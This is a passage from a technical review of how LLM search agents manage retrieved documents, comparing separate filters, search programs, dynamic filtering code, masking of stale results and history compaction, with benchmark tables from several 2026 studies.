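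Like the other two systems, the Programmatic Search Agent still uses a 0.8-billion-parameter model as a filter to extract passages. The experiment therefore shows the value of letting the reasoner control a weak filter, but does not test removing the filter. The reasoner can give the model a new instruction or rerun it on other documents, but the model may still miss the evidence.

Commercial search tools have similar features. Qian and colleagues took their idea from Perplexity's "Search as Code", in which models write search workflows in Python (The Decoder, *Perplexity's "Search as Code" lets AI models write their own search pipelines*). The abstract of a PyData conference talk on the approach reports 85.1% lower token use, but for a single task, which covered more than 200 software vulnerabilities.

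Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) gives more detailed figures. The company's basic search tool loads every result into the context. In newer versions, Claude writes code that filters the results first.

| Benchmark and model | Basic search | With filtering code |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% |
| BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% |
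| DeepsearchQA, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% |
| DeepsearchQA, Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% |

DeepsearchQA asks for lists of answers, and its scores are F1. The gains average 11 points, with 24% fewer input tokens. Price-weighted token use, however, fell for Sonnet 4.6 but rose for Opus 4.6, presumably because Opus wrote more code. These are large gains for capable models, but the inputs were full HTML web pages, which contain far more clutter than the short passages in most filter experiments.

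### Hiding old documents

The reasoner can also read every document in full and have old ones hidden afterwards. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (June 2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues kept the results of an agent's five most recent turns and replaced older results with a placeholder showing which tool the agent called and with what arguments. The agent's reasoning stays in the context, and the agent can reopen hidden pages from a store.

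The study covered models with 4 to 284 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results on BrowseComp-Plus. AgentIR, a retriever trained for search agents, is stronger than BM25.

| Model and retriever | Unmasked | Masked | Extra tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, BM25 | 28.9% | 35.5% | 32.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, AgentIR | 54.9% | 63.0% | 20.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, AgentIR | 62.9% | 74.6% | 53.5 |
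| GPT-OSS-120B, AgentIR | 79.4% | 79.5% | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max, AgentIR | 80.5% | 84.3% | 57.7 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch, AgentIR | 80.7% | 79.6% | 48.3 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the balance between retriever and reasoner. With a weak retriever, masking helps only moderately because the context contains little evidence. It helps most when a good retriever finds the evidence but the reasoner has trouble separating it from the rest. If the reasoner can already do this, masking removes evidence it might have used. Masking corrected about three wrong answers for every right answer it spoiled with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, compared with about one for every one with GPT-OSS-120B.

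The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of no benefit. Tongyi-DeepResearch lost 1.1 points, or about nine questions, which could be chance. GPT-OSS-120B lost 4.8 points on GAIA, a test of general assistants, but gained 8.0 on xBench-DeepSearch. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max gained 3.8 points on BrowseComp-Plus despite a high starting score, but almost nothing on the three live-web benchmarks.

Agents also make more tool calls with masking, which may account for some of the gains, although the extra calls brought almost no benefit for GPT-OSS-120B. Zhang and colleagues found that models paid little attention to old documents and that agents mostly reopened either the latest page or the first one. This helps explain why hiding the pages in between often does little harm.

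### Compared with a separate filter

The designs differ in which model judges the documents and whether the reasoner can return to them.

| Design | Information available for the judgment | Who reads the retrieved text | Access to the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filter | whatever the request contains | the filter | usually none |
| Own notes | the reasoner's full context | the reasoner, in full | still in the context |
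| Previews | the reasoner's full context | the reasoner, only what it opens | in SEEDS, until the next search |
| Programs | full context for the program, an instruction for the extractor | small search models | in the store |
| Masking | the reasoner's full context | the reasoner, in full | can be reopened |

Previews and programs spare the reasoner most of the reading, as a separate filter does. With notes and masking, the reasoner still reads everything, so it can notice a fact that no request mentioned, but it may also judge the documents by its own mistaken assumptions.

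*MuninAI* (2026), a system that answers questions from research papers, first summarized each passage to save tokens, but the answering model often declined to answer because the summaries left out information it needed. The finished system reads the original text despite using more tokens. It reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with 82% when the right papers were supplied in full.

Some kinds of selection help less when the reasoner is stronger. When Liu and colleagues replaced QwQ-32B with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, adding previews to Search-o1 raised scores by 1.0 point on HotpotQA and 1.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, lowered them by 1.4 on Natural Questions and made no difference on Humanity's Last Exam. The reasoner still opened 44% to 61% fewer documents, so the remaining benefit was mostly that it had less to read. In Anthropic's results, however, Opus 4.6 gained more from filtering code than the weaker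 Sonnet 4.6 on both benchmarks.

A small model that condenses text for a strong one can limit the strong model's performance. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested history compaction on long programming and research tasks. On PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce research papers, clearing old tool results gave about the same scores as having the agent summarize its own history. Methods that discarded more, including summaries by a smaller model, lowered some agents' scores by up to 20 points. These tasks are not searches, and the agents could reread their own files, so the results are only indirect evidence about filters.

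*Harness-Search* (2026) provides evidence for separating roles. Its system uses separate components to manage memory, audit summaries and judge relevance. Recall was 3.4 points lower, at 54.4%, when a single agent did the same work with structured tools, and describing the three roles in one agent's prompt did not close the gap. The comparison does not show how much the relevance judge contributed, because it changes all three roles at once and removing the memory component was particularly damaging.

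The direct comparisons so far use untrained filters: MAIN-RAG and Search-o1 in the SEEDS experiments, and general-purpose summarizers in *SimpleSearch-VL*. The papers on AutoRefine, SE-Search, the Programmatic Search Agent and masking do not test their designs against a filter trained like D2Plan's or RECON's. A fair test would use the same reasoner, retriever and search limits for each design and count every token the models read or write. It should also include combined designs, such as one where the reasoner chooses pages from previews, has a filter condense the long ones and reopens an original when its summary looks doubtful.
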